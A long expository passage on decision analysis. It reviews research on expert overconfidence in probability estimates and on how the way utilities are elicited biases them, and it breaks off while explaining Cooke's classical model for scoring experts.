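
In 1976, Ed Capen of the oil company Atlantic Richfield published a test of technical people in his industry. Hefner (1992), in *Comparison of Deterministic and Probabilistic Reserve Estimates*, recounts that Capen asked ten questions and had people answer each with a range that was 90% likely to contain the true answer. On average, people's ranges contained fewer than four of the ten answers, whereas a well-calibrated person's would contain about nine.

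The quiz asked general-knowledge questions, so the engineers' training did not help them. If errors follow a bell curve, their ranges needed to be more than three times as wide. The Harvard students whose ranges between the 0.01 and 0.99 fractiles missed 46% of true values needed to widen them by about the same factor. The quiz suggests that engineers are no better than students at setting ranges for questions outside engineering, but it does not show how well engineers do in their own field.

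Capen also concluded that people give much the same range whatever confidence level they aim for, and that this range will contain the truth 35% to 40% of the time. He suspected that people enjoy coming close, which tempts them to make their ranges narrow. An article from the Society of Petroleum Engineers reports that he blamed the same tendency for the oil industry's massive overspending and low returns. He may be right, but overspending could have other causes, such as managers quoting a low cost to get a project approved.

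Hefner tested practising engineers on five oil wells in a Colorado field. The wells had run dry, so he knew how much each had produced. He gave the engineers the real data in four stages, beginning with data on the rock and ending with years of production figures. At each stage they estimated how much oil was still to come. They gave a single best figure, as they normally would, and then the amounts they thought the well had a 90%, a 50% and a 10% chance of exceeding.

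Most of the engineers built the three figures around their usual estimate, a habit Tversky and Kahneman called anchoring. Their errors followed a pattern. A well's output falls as the pressure drops, and engineers describe the shape of this decline with an exponent, b. If b is zero, output falls by the same percentage every year. If b is higher, the percentage shrinks over time and the well keeps producing for longer. For wells that start at the same rate with the same initial decline and never have to close, total output is proportional to 1/(1 − b), so a well with a b of 0.6 would produce two and a half times as much as one with a b of zero.

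The best-fitting exponents (b) for Hefner's five wells ranged from 0 to 0.8. The engineers did poorly on the low figure when b was near zero and on the high figure when b was high, as we would expect if they had a typical well in mind and made their ranges too narrow to cover unusual ones. They had more trouble with the high figure than the low one. The study includes individual charts for only eleven engineers, who all judged the same five wells, so we can't reliably estimate the profession's hit rate from it.

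Experience with a well can also make an engineer's estimates seem better than they are. Hefner describes a study by Scott Digert in which petroleum engineering students estimated the reserves of four wells year by year. Their estimates of each well's total output moved towards the truth as the well aged, but their estimates of the oil still in the ground did not. Suppose a well will produce 100,000 barrels in all, and an engineer always overestimates the remaining oil by 50%. At the start, his estimate of the total is 50% too high. After the well has produced 80,000 barrels, he estimates that 30,000 remain instead of 20,000, so his estimate of the total is only 10% too high. It has improved only because most of the oil has already been measured. A company that buys the well at that point is paying for the remaining oil, which he still overestimates by 50%.

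### Seven engineers and one embankment

The most quoted test of engineers in their own field used a trial embankment that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built on clay. In 1976 Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke published seven soil and foundation specialists' predictions of the height at which the clay would give way. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the seven as "internationally known" and reports that each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the ranges contained it.

 

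If the seven engineers had been well calibrated and their errors unrelated, the chance of all seven ranges missing would have been 1 in 128. But they were all judging the same clay, and if they relied on the same measurement of its strength, a misleading measurement could have made them all wrong. In the extreme case, seven perfectly calibrated engineers who gave identical ranges would all miss together half the time. The result is a reason to be cautious about eminent experts' judgments, but one embankment isn't enough to tell how overconfident they usually are.

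Slovic and colleagues also report a test of car mechanics. Students first saw a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, with six main branches and a seventh for all other problems. They assigned 7.8% of failures to the seventh. Another group saw the diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have assigned 46.8% to "other", but they assigned only about twice as much as the first group. Mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. An engineer who lists four ways in which a production line could fail may likewise underestimate the chance that it will fail in some other way.

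For the most serious engineering risks, there are hardly any outcomes to check estimates against. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance that the core of a nuclear reactor would melt, and its analysts set limits on each failure rate much as the students had done. A review committee wrote in 1978 that it was "certain that the error bands are understated", but it could not say by how much. Lichtenstein and colleagues had warned that such errors compound when an analysis has several levels. If three independent safeguards must all fail, the distance on a logarithmic scale between the middle estimate and the upper limit is multiplied by the square root of three. If the upper limit for each safeguard is set at three times its middle estimate when it should be nine times, the combined limit is therefore about 7 times the combined middle estimate instead of 45.

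About 1 in 300 dams fails when its reservoir is first filled, but engineers usually did not calculate a probability of failure for a new dam. A congressional committee blamed the 1976 collapse of the Teton Dam on engineers who were certain they had solved the problems that came up during construction.

### Forecasts of share prices

Share prices suit a test better, because outcomes arrive quickly and a forecaster with an ordinary portfolio can't influence them. Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein, who later helped to develop the SRI interview, published a large experiment on share prices in 1972. *Probabilistic Forecasts of Stock Prices and Earnings* (Yates, McDaniel and Brown, 1991) reports that the 72 participants forecast the prices of 12 stocks over successive two-week periods for 20 weeks. They assigned probabilities to five results: a fall of more than 3%, a fall of 1% to 3%, a change of less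 than 1% either way, a rise of 1% to 3%, and a rise of more than 3%.

Staël von Holstein graded the 72 participants with a quadratic rule and compared them with someone who gave each of the five possible results a 20% probability every time. Such a person always scores 0.80 under Brier's formula, in which lower scores are better. Only 3 participants did better. The statisticians came first, followed by stock-market experts, business students, business teachers and bankers.

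*Effects of task format on probabilistic forecasting of stock prices* (Onkal and Muradoglu, 1996) reports that equal probabilities also beat the forecasters in an earlier study of security analysts (Bartos, 1969).

The usual excuse, that nobody can predict share prices, explains why the experts could not beat the benchmark but not why they did worse than it. In an efficient market, prices already reflect everything the public knows, so an analyst's knowledge gives him no advantage. But if the five results are equally likely, an analyst who wrongly thinks he can tell the stocks apart, and puts 60% on one result and 10% on each of the others, will score 1.00 on average, which is worse than the 0.80 he would get by putting 20% on each.

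However, the equal-probability benchmark can reflect some knowledge of price changes, because it does well only if the five results are about equally common, which depends on where the experimenter puts the boundaries. A banker who had never studied two-week price changes had to work out for himself how large they usually are. Staël von Holstein also accepted that two weeks was a much shorter period than professionals were used to.

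Yates and colleagues therefore tried a longer period, asking 14 undergraduates and 17 graduate students in finance courses to forecast how the share prices of 31 companies would change over the first quarter of 1986, using six ranges. The students had ten days and could consult any source except one another. Onkal and Muradoglu later tested 13 professional portfolio managers at a brokerage house in Turkey, who forecast the prices of 32 Istanbul stocks one week ahead, using eight ranges. The next table gives the typical scores. The two columns cannot be compared because the tasks differed.

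| Forecaster | United States, one quarter | Istanbul, one week |
|---|---|---|
| More experienced group | 1.20 (graduate students) | 0.94 (portfolio managers) |
| Less experienced group | 1.15 (undergraduates) | 1.04 (business students) |
| Equal probabilities | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Past frequencies for all stocks | 0.73 | 0.77 |

In the American study, the graduates had taken more finance courses and were more likely to have worked in finance, but they did worse than the undergraduates. Yates and colleagues think the undergraduates knew that they knew little and gave similar forecasts for every stock. The graduates varied their forecasts more between stocks, probably in response to signs that predicted nothing. Neither group could tell which stocks would end up in a given range of price changes, and they gave slightly lower probabilities to the stocks that did than to those that did not.

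The quarter was also unusual, with about 61% of the stocks rising by more than 10%, compared with 28% in the background figures that the students received. One strong market can give a sensible forecaster a bad score, but someone who had copied the 28% and the other past frequencies would have scored 0.73 in the same market.

The prizes may have made the forecasts worse. Yates and colleagues explained that an honest forecast gave the best expected score, but they paid bonuses of $5 to $30 only to the five best forecasters. Someone who wants to come first among 31 has a reason to make bold forecasts and hope for luck, although bonuses this small probably tempted few people.

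Forecasts of company earnings, which depend less on the mood of other traders, were better calibrated. Even so, the typical scores were 1.10 for undergraduates and 1.25 for graduates, both worse than the 0.83 that equal probabilities would have scored.

The results for the Turkish portfolio managers only partly support the claim that expertise hurts. The managers did better than the students at distinguishing between stocks and on the parts of the score that a forecaster can control. Yet only 5 of the 13 scored better than a forecast of equal probabilities, and forecasts using the previous week's frequencies across the whole market were clearly better than theirs. Overrating their knowledge apparently hurt their scores more than the knowledge helped.

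### Bankers on interest rates

Irwin Kabus described a more practical use of such forecasts in a 1976 *Harvard Business Review* article. At the Morgan Guaranty Trust Company, senior bankers assigned probabilities to possible levels of a future interest rate, and the bank combined their answers into one distribution. Kabus recommended the method to other firms. The bankers had better conditions for forecasting than most executives, because they dealt with interest rates every day and soon learned what the rate turned out to be.

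A bank's record of this kind grows slowly, however. If ten bankers forecast one rate every quarter, they produce 40 distributions a year, but there are only four outcomes to check them against. The bankers' errors will be much alike, because they read the same news and talk to one another. A bank would need five years to collect 20 outcomes, which is still too few to judge the forecasts with confidence.

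### Research managers and their own projects

Research managers who estimate a project's chance of success are judging an outcome they partly control. In 1969 William Souder examined whether their probabilities were a valid guide to how their projects turned out. The best-known record came from Sandoz, a Swiss drug company, where Balthasar, Boschi and Menke reported in 1978 that projects had succeeded about as often as staff had predicted.

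This is good evidence that the probabilities were useful for planning. If a company gives 20 projects a 30% chance each and six succeed, it has hired about the right number of people for the next stage. A drug company has some of the advantages of a weather service, because it judges many similar projects and knows from its own past how often compounds fail at each stage of testing.

But managers can be well calibrated in such a record without having good judgment. Suppose that every project starts with an even chance of success, and managers toss a coin to assign 0.7 to half of them and 0.3 to the rest. The firm gives the first group its best chemists, which raises their chances to 0.7, and underfunds the second group, whose chances fall to 0.3. After ten years the managers will look perfectly calibrated, although they knew nothing when they made their forecasts. To rule this out, the firm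 would have to keep the forecasts from the people who allocate the money, which would defeat the purpose of making them.

Selection can distort a record in the other direction. Suppose half of all proposals have a 0.4 chance of success and half have a 0.6 chance, and a manager's estimates are too high or too low by 0.2 at random, so he is right on average. The firm approves every project he puts at 0.6 or more. Half of these have an estimate of 0.6 and a true chance of 0.4, and the others have an estimate of 0.8 and a true chance of 0.6. Their average estimate is 0.7, but only half of them succeed. The firm turned down all the projects he underestimated, so nobody will discover those errors.

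Publication was also selective. Kabus and the Sandoz team described methods that their organisations had adopted, and a company whose forecasts had failed badly would have had little reason to publish them.

### Doctors and bridge players

Doctors see many similar patients and often learn quickly whether they were right. In 1981 Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead published a study of physicians who examined 1,531 patients with a cough and estimated the probability that each had pneumonia. X-rays then showed which patients had it. The physicians' estimates were far too high. Even among patients given a probability of nearly 90%, no more than about one in five had pneumonia.

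Only about 3% of the patients had pneumonia, so a high probability is hard to justify. Suppose a sound in the chest is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in the others. Hearing it then raises the probability from 3% to only about 24%, by Bayes' theorem. A physician who thinks mainly of how well the symptoms fit pneumonia will give a much higher probability. Some of the signs may also be uninformative. Yates and colleagues cite evidence that experienced physicians consistently respond to symptoms with no reliable connection to their patients' condition.

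A physician may also say 90% because missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. That is a sensible reason to order the X-ray, but it does not make pneumonia more likely. Inflating the probability for this reason can cause harm when someone else relies on the number. Lichtenstein and colleagues imagine a doctor who should choose one treatment if the probability of a disease is above 0.4 and another if it is below. If he says 0.45 when the right figure is 0.35, the patient gets the wrong treatment.

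Expert bridge players did much better. In bridge, one pair of players commits to winning a certain number of tricks, and this commitment is the contract. In 1987 Gideon Keren asked players, after the bidding but before the play, for the probability that the contract would succeed. The experts were almost perfectly calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident.

Research managers can assign more staff to a promising project or abandon a poor one. The players could influence the result only during the few minutes a hand lasts, and against two opponents trying to stop them. Keren's test is therefore a clearer example of good calibration than the record of a research department.

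### Practice, feedback and expertise

Murphy had credited the weather forecasters' success to practice. A stronger version of this explanation is that repetition and prompt feedback produce calibration, and that knowledge of the subject matters less. This fits the embankment predictions, since an engineer may never have predicted a failure height before and can't try again the next day. It also fits the results for expert bridge players, who learn the outcome of every hand within minutes.

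The amateurs fit it less well, because they also learn at once whether a contract has succeeded, and a keen club player sees thousands of hands. The experts had played more and against better opponents, but they had also studied the odds, such as how often the missing cards of a suit divide evenly between two hands. Keren's comparison therefore can't separate the effect of practice from that of knowledge.

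The physicians are a harder case because they made the same kind of judgment repeatedly and usually learned whether the patients they sent for an X-ray had pneumonia. Those patients would have included most of the ones they thought very likely to have it, so feedback was available where their estimates were worst. But in everyday practice they only decided whether to order an X-ray and did not write down probabilities. A doctor who learned that a patient's lungs were clear therefore had no recorded estimate, such as 90%, to compare with the result.

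John Pratt, who had devised the measure of risk aversion, told Lichtenstein and colleagues about an expert who predicted attendance at 175 films or double bills in two local cinemas over more than a year. The expert gave a median, quartiles and "astonishingly" high and low figures for each, and learned the outcomes throughout. Only 5% of the true figures fell outside the extremes, compared with 38% for Harvard students given the same instruction. But the expert's interquartile ranges, which should have contained about half the true figures, contained only 37%, hardly more than the students' did. If attendance at each film was independent of the others, a well-calibrated person would have a result that low in fewer than one in a thousand such records.

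The film expert improved only in the first few days. The expert's errors were also no larger when the ranges were wider, so the expert seems to have had no sense of which films were hard to predict. This is only one person's record, but it is evidence against the idea that a year of outcomes will cure overconfidence by itself. In Staël von Holstein's stock-market experiment, people likewise hardly improved in 20 weeks, although they received their scores every two weeks. They may have learned little from a single score because it mixes bad luck with bad judgment and does not show forecasters that they should spread their probability more widely.

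Even weather forecasters did badly on one set of questions. In 1971 Staël von Holstein reported on 28 people who divided their probability among ranges of temperature up to five days ahead and of total rainfall over five days. From his results, Lichtenstein and colleagues estimated that the interquartile ranges contained only 27% of the true values, and that 30% fell outside the 0.01 and 0.99 fractiles. Both figures are close to the students', and the 27% is far below the Denver forecasters' 45%. Daily experience of the weather was evidently not enough to make people accurate when the form of the question or the period ahead was unfamiliar.

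People can also misread their own record. Slovic and colleagues point out in their 1977 review that many decisions turn out much the same even if the estimates behind them were poor, so the errors go unnoticed. They describe an experiment by Fischhoff and Beyth in which people tried to recall their earlier predictions. When an event had since happened, people remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. In another experiment, people who succeeded early in a repetitive task later overestimated how many successes they had achieved.

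The pump firm's marketing manager could make both mistakes. If she gives strong demand a probability of 0.6 and demand is strong, a year later she may remember having said 0.8 and conclude that she should trust herself more. A dated note of the 0.6 would prevent this and cost the firm almost nothing. After a few dozen forecasts, she could also check how often the events she had given a probability of 0.6 happened.

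## Whether elicited utilities can be trusted: tests since the 1970s

The pump firm can compare its marketing manager's probabilities with sales, but no later event can show that the owners' utility of 0.52 for their present assets was wrong. If they stay out of the market and demand turns out to be strong, they have had bad luck, which is not evidence about their attitude to risk. Their satisfaction with the result is also a poor test because, as Slovic and colleagues suggested, people may convince themselves that they really wanted whatever they got.

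Analysts therefore have to judge utilities by weaker standards. People should give much the same answers next month if nothing has changed. Different methods of questioning should produce the same curve, and people should still endorse the choices it implies after thinking them over. *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment* (1982), an article on finding out what patients want, warned that existing methods could disagree even within one clinical setting and might not reflect rules that a patient would wish to follow.

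Stability seems the easiest standard to meet. *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error* describes an experiment on air pollution policies that differed in cost, illness and deaths. People's direct judgments of the possible results were reliable and changed little over two weeks. But stable judgments may still be the wrong numbers. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown*, point out that there is no reason to expect direct judgments to work as utilities in an expected-utility calculation. An oil operator may always say that a gain of $300,000 is halfway between nothing and $600,000, and still prefer a sure $200,000 to an even chance of $600,000 or nothing. A misleading question can also get the same misleading answer twice, so agreement between methods is a harder test.

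### The same wealth, described as a gain or a loss

Kahneman and Tversky warned in *Prospect Theory. An Analysis of Decision Making Under Risk* that subtle changes in how an analyst asks for utilities can markedly affect the values people express. In 1979 they published two imaginary problems that illustrate this. They asked 70 people to suppose that they had received 1,000 Israeli pounds on top of whatever they owned, and 68 others to suppose that they had received 2,000. Each group then chose between a sure result and a gamble.

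| Bonus | Sure result | Gamble with even chances | Chose the sure result | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Gain 500 | Gain 1,000 or nothing | 84% | 16% |
| 2,000 | Lose 500 | Lose 1,000 or nothing | 31% | 69% |

In both problems, the sure result leaves a person 1,500 richer than before, and the gamble leaves him either 1,000 or 2,000 richer. Anyone whose utility depends only on total wealth must therefore choose the same way in both. Nobody answered both versions, so no individual contradicted himself, but if the two groups were alike, the wording changed the choices of at least half the people.

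Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, prospect theory, is that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. They are cautious about gains, take risks to avoid losses, and feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. They ignore the bonus because it is the same whichever option they choose.

This supports the Harvard analysts' complaint about questions on gains and losses, which had led them to ask about asset positions instead. But the people in the experiment had read about the bonus a moment earlier and still ignored it. Owners may ignore their $10 million in the same way when an analyst asks them to compare final assets of $5 million and $19 million. The analyst's curve over total assets would then bend at $10 million, and the bend would stay there after the firm had grown to $15 million. Asking about total assets removes a contradiction from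 the answers, but it doesn't ensure that people think about their total wealth.

### Thirty curves, sorted by the question

The early field interviews gave a hint of another problem. Fishburn and Kochenberger re-analysed 30 published utility curves and found that 28 had a clear shape. The most common shape was risk-seeking below the reference point and risk-averse above it, as prospect theory predicts.

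In *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1981) objected to combining all these curves because some interviewers had asked for certainty equivalents and others for probability equivalents. The curves look very different when sorted by question.

| Shape of the curve | Certainty equivalents | Probability equivalents |
|---|---|---|
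| Risk-seeking below, risk-averse above | 12 | 1 |
| Risk-averse below, risk-seeking above | 0 | 7 |
| Risk-seeking throughout | 4 | 1 |
| Risk-averse throughout | 1 | 2 |

The "typical" shape was common only among people who had given certainty equivalents. However, all the probability equivalents came from Grayson's oil operators and Green's chemical managers, so the table can't separate the effect of the question from the effect of the occupation, and oil operators may just like long shots.

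The curves are also less informative about individuals than about the group. Fishburn and Kochenberger measured how much steeper each curve was for losses than for gains in two ways, by fitting a straight line on each side of the reference point and by fitting exponential curves. The medians were nearly the same, at 4.9 and 4.7, but the two measures were almost uncorrelated across individuals. For one of Grayson's operators, the straight lines gave a ratio of 19.8 and the exponential curves gave 0.9. Fishburn and Kochenberger thought that the agreement of the medians despite these individual differences strengthened their general finding, but it would not have helped an analyst advising that operator.

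Answers about losses were also more erratic than answers about gains. On average, the squared errors of the best-fitting curves were almost four times as large for losses. Fishburn and Kochenberger suspected that people find it harder to give reliable answers about losses.

### One person, two curves

To find out whether the question itself was responsible, researchers had to ask the same people both ways. In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) used each person's first answer to build the second question. Suppose an executive says that an even chance of $100,000 or nothing is worth $50,000 to him. Later, the analyst offers him a sure $50,000 and asks what chance of $100,000 would be just as good. He should say 0.5, because he has already valued that gamble at $50,000. The test is fair even to someone who misjudges probabilities,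 as long as he misjudges an even chance the same way both times.

Hershey and Schoemaker ran four experiments, asking about gains and about losses and putting the two questions in both orders. They found serious inconsistencies in all four. The size of the discrepancy depended on how cautious a person's first answer was and on whether the question was about gains or losses.

Their preferred explanation is a shift in the reference point. When the analyst names a sure $50,000 at the start, the executive begins to think of it as his. The gamble then looks like a chance to gain another $50,000 or lose the $50,000 he has. If he feels losses twice as strongly as gains, he will want a chance p for which

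p × 50,000 = (1 − p) × 2 × 50,000

so he will say 0.67. His utility for $50,000 is then 0.50 by one method and 0.67 by the other.

Hershey and Schoemaker also considered random error, which can bias a utility curve, but not in the pattern they observed. None of five other explanations, including anchoring and regret, could account for the whole pattern alone.

Differences much smaller than 0.17 can change a decision. The pump firm's owners had a utility of 0.52 for staying out and 0.51 for launching. If another form of question had given 0.50 for their present assets and the other utilities had stayed the same, launching would have had the higher utility.

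The choice between the two methods is only one of the analyst's decisions. *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions*, which Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker published in 1982, names four others that change the curve:

- the probabilities and sums in the gambles
- whether a gamble mixes gains with losses
- whether the person takes on a risk or passes it to someone else
- the story around the choice

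An analyst can ask an oil operator for the lowest price at which he would sell a risky lease, or ask whether he would give up a sure sum to get the same lease. Under expected utility theory, the answers should agree if his final assets are the same in both cases, but in practice they differ. Hershey and his colleagues concluded that it was difficult to speak of "the" utility function of a given person.

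Johnson and Schkade (1989), in *Bias in Utility Assessments*, found that the direction and size of the bias depended on the probability and the sums in the gamble, and that showing people an explicit starting figure could change both. Analysts therefore have little reason to hope that they can measure the bias once and subtract it.

### Comparing two gambles

One possible source of error was the use of a sure result in the questions. In another of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 problems, 80% of 95 people preferred a sure 3,000 to a 0.80 chance of 4,000. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning 4,000 has a utility of 1, this choice implies that 3,000 has a utility above 0.80. But 65% of the same people preferred a 0.20 chance of 4,000 to a 0.25 chance of 3,000, which implies a utility below 0.80. The second choice is the same as the first with both chances divided by four. Kahneman and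 Tversky called the extra appeal of a sure result the certainty effect.

Both standard methods put a sure sum in every question. McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, replaced it with a second gamble. Suppose an analyst wants the oil operator's utility for a gain of $80,000, on a scale where losing $100,000 is 0 and gaining $600,000 is 1. He offers an even chance of gaining $80,000 or losing $100,000. He then asks what chance of gaining $600,000, and otherwise losing $100,000, would be equally good. If the operator says 0.22, then

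0.5 × u($80,000) = 0.22

and the utility is 0.44. The operator's certainty equivalent had given 0.50. The gap is what we would expect if he had accepted too low a sure sum because he liked its being sure.

The worst result is the same in every question, and no question uses an earlier answer, so a mistake in one answer does not affect the whole curve. McCord and de Neufville reported experimental support for their procedure. According to Smith and von Winterfeldt, it produces utilities that depend less on the probabilities in the gambles, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

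Later experiments gave conflicting evidence on how much of the problem sure sums cause. In *Uncertainty Equivalents*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2011) also had people compare gambles with gambles. Expected utility fit people's choices well when the options were far from certain, but failed near certainty for about 40% of people. This supports McCord and de Neufville's method, which avoids sure sums. But in 2024, Christina McGranaghan, Kirby Nielsen and colleagues tested 900 people online and found no systematic preference of the kind that Kahneman and Tversky's two problems seem to reveal. They asked people to value the options as well as choose between them, and showed that random error in choices could produce the pattern seen in those problems. If they are right, an analyst may gain as much from repeating questions as from removing the sure sums.

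### The trade-off method

Comparing gambles still requires people to understand the difference between a 0.22 chance and a 0.30 chance. Wakker and Deneffe wanted a method that would work even for someone who distorts probabilities.

Suppose an executive values every extra dollar equally but treats a 50% chance of the better result as if it were 42%, which is about what Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates imply for a typical person. He will exchange a 50% chance of $200,000, with nothing otherwise, for a sure $84,000. The analyst then gives $84,000 a utility of 0.5 and draws a risk-averse curve, although the executive's utility for money is a straight line.

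The trade-off method asks him to compare these two gambles instead:

- an even chance of $100,000, and otherwise $50,000
- an even chance of some larger sum, and otherwise nothing

The analyst raises the larger sum until the executive finds the gambles equally good, which happens at $169,000. The analyst then puts $169,000 in place of the $100,000 and repeats the question, and the executive says $238,000. If p is the weight that he gives to the better result, and sums are in thousands of dollars, his two answers mean that

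p × [u(169) − u(100)] = (1 − p) × [u(50) − u(0)]

p × [u(238) − u(169)] = (1 − p) × [u(50) − u(0)]

The right-hand sides are the same, so the step from $100,000 to $169,000 adds as much utility as the step from $169,000 to $238,000. This holds whether p is 0.5 or 0.42, because p cancels out. Both steps are $69,000 long, so the analyst correctly concludes that the curve is straight. If the second answer had been $260,000, the second step would have been longer than the first, and the curve would have flattened as money increased.

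Since p cancels out, the analyst does not need to know it. He can replace the even chance with an uncertain event, such as a rival's well striking oil, or just say that the executive will "probably" get the larger sum. The executive only has to give the event or the word the same weight in every question.

The method takes more questions than the usual methods, and its gambles are more complicated. It also brings back the chain of answers that McCord and de Neufville wanted to avoid. If the executive carelessly says $179,000 the first time, he will say $248,000 the second time. The steps will then be $79,000 and $69,000, so he will look as if he enjoys risk.

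Wakker and Deneffe tried the trade-off method in classrooms, with imaginary sums of money and years of life. People were more cautious about years of life than about money, but the method gave utility curves that bent about equally for both. They concluded that the extra caution came from larger departures from expected utility, not from the value people put on additional years. Everyone answered the trade-off questions first, because the later questions used those answers, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison.

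A doctor should leave out this extra caution if it comes from patients misjudging the odds of surviving an operation, so that the treatment plan doesn't repeat their mistake. But if patients understand the odds and simply hate to gamble with their lives, a doctor who leaves their caution out of the utility curve will recommend operations they don't want.

The evidence that people distort probabilities has another possible explanation. Wilcox (2016) showed that someone who follows expected utility, but whose attitude to risk varies from moment to moment, can have average certainty equivalents that look like distortion. Suppose a person's utility for a sum x is x to the power 0.5 half of the time and x to the power 1.5 the rest of the time. He values a 0.1 chance of $100 at $1 in the first case and about $21.50 in the second, so his average is about $11.30, more than the gamble's average payoff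 of $10. He values a 0.9 chance at $81 or $93.20, which averages $87.10, less than the $90 it would pay on average. He appears to exaggerate small chances and play down large ones, even though he uses the stated probabilities each time.

### Are there preferences to measure?

So far the repairs assume that the executive has a definite attitude to risk and that bad questions distort it. On this view the analyst's job resembles correcting a faulty scale. Smith and von Winterfeldt cite a 2001 article by Han Bleichrodt and colleagues that does exactly this, using descriptive models of choice to remove biases from the answers. In the earlier example, an analyst who knows that the executive feels losses twice as strongly as gains can work backwards from his answer of 0.67:

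0.67/(0.67 + 2 × 0.33) = 0.50

The corrected figure agrees with the certainty equivalent. But to make the correction, the analyst has to know that losses count double for this person, and Fishburn and Kochenberger's two measures of that ratio hardly agreed for individuals. A correction based on the average person ignores individual differences, as does widening every expert's ranges by the same factor.

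Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff came to the more radical view that people often construct a preference when asked for it. A 1971 experiment by Lichtenstein and Slovic shows why. One bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1, while another gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $2. Both pay about $3.95 on average. People chose between pairs of bets like these and later stated the lowest price they would accept for each bet. Of 173 people, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

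It's hard to say which bet these people really preferred. They may start from the size of the prize when they set a price, since both are sums of money, but give more weight to the chance of winning when they choose. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless experiments had produced the result, but in 1979 they found the same reversals with real money and better controls. By 1977 Slovic and colleagues had already written that researchers on choice kept finding that what people did depended heavily on the nature of the task.

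The finding that a starting figure can change the direction of the bias fits better with the view that people construct their preferences when asked than with the view that they have fixed preferences which a faulty question distorts. Yet people do not construct every preference. They already prefer $200,000 to $100,000 before any interview, and the owners of the pump firm surely knew that they did not want to risk half of their assets on a coin toss for a small profit. Fischhoff argued in 1991 that people may hold a few basic values and have to work out what these imply for an unfamiliar question. An oil operator who has shared the cost of wells for 20 years may know what chance of success he requires, while a manager who has never thought about a 0.22 chance of $600,000 has to invent an answer.

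If the manager invents his utilities during the interview, the analyst is partly responsible for the result. The analyst can't defend a recommendation by saying that he only measured what was already there, and he has to take care that his examples and opening figures don't supply the answer.

### Contradictions as prompts for thought

Decision analysts treated contradictions as a reason to think again, as Raiffa and Schlaifer had done in their interviews. This reply does not depend on which view is correct. Wakker and Deneffe designed their method for advising people, and wrote that inconsistencies were "to be resolved rather than accepted". Savage had described the same task in 1954, in advice that Smith and von Winterfeldt quote. He said that anyone who tentatively accepts a normative theory should study the cases where it seems to lead him astray, and decide by reflection whether to keep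 his first impression or accept what the theory implies.

The analyst would show the executive his two utilities for $50,000 and explain that they describe the same gamble. The executive may realise that he had begun to treat the $50,000 as his own, and decide that 0.50 is the better figure. Or he may decide that giving up money already promised to him really would hurt more. In that case, the analyst should include that feeling in the description of the results instead of treating it as an error.

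The reply depends on people wanting to be consistent once they see the conflict, and experiments on this have had mixed results. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for and against the sure-thing principle, Savage's rule that a choice between two options should ignore whatever they have in common. Most of those who had violated the rule stood by their choices. In 2022 Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow, and later showed them where their choices had broken those rules. Many had wanted to follow the standard rules, and many changed their choices to fit them. The later procedure is closer to a good interview because the person has already endorsed the rule, but that endorsement may also make people feel obliged to follow it.

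A client who reconciles his answers has a coherent utility curve, but a different interviewer might have led him to a different one. The analyst should therefore still check whether other plausible curves would change the decision.

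## Larger records of expert accuracy, from the 1990s to 2026

Events can show that an expert's probabilities are wrong, though not that the owners' utility curve is. The early tests mostly judged experts as a group and found them overconfident. That finding doesn't help the owners of the pump firm decide, before the sales figures come in, whether to believe a consultant or their marketing manager when the two disagree. From the 1990s, researchers collected records large enough to compare experts with one another and to test ways of picking out the good ones in advance.

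### Testing experts on their own field

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology who had trained as a philosopher, came to the problem through nuclear safety. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 printed its experts' estimates, which differed enormously. In the interview *Building on Foundations* (2021), Cooke recalls that these differences made people ask how to combine and check such estimates. He proposed a method with Max Mendel and Wim Thijs in 1988 and set it out in a book in 1991. The method is known as the classical model because it treats each expert as a hypothesis in a classical statistical test.

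The analyst asks each expert about the quantities the client wants to know, and also asks ten or more test questions. He knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the expert does not. For every quantity, the expert gives her 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95 fractiles, so the outer two form a 90% range.

The test questions must come from the expert's own field. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, rule out almanac questions such as the population of Venice, so an engineer can no longer object that the test has nothing to do with engineering. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, say the best test questions concern figures on the same subject that will be published soon after the interview. For example, an analyst in November 2019 who wanted forecasts of the number of unvaccinated European children in 2030 could have asked about the numbers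 for 2015 to 2018, if the official figures were due in December. The method assumes that experts who do well on the test questions will also do well on the client's questions.

### From answers to weights

A perfectly calibrated expert expects 5% of the true values to fall below her 0.05 fractile, 45% between that and her median, 45% between her median and her 0.95 fractile, and 5% above. Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, measures the distance between these expected shares, p, and the observed shares, s, over N questions:

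distance = 2N × sum of s ln(s/p)

The distance is zero if the shares match exactly. The analyst then uses the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom to find the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. This probability is the expert's accuracy score.

An expert could get a good accuracy score with very wide ranges, so Cooke also rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's fractiles and the true value, and extends it by a tenth of its length at each end. If g is the share of this interval that lies between two neighbouring fractiles (or between an outer fractile and the end of the interval), then

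information = sum of p ln(p/g)

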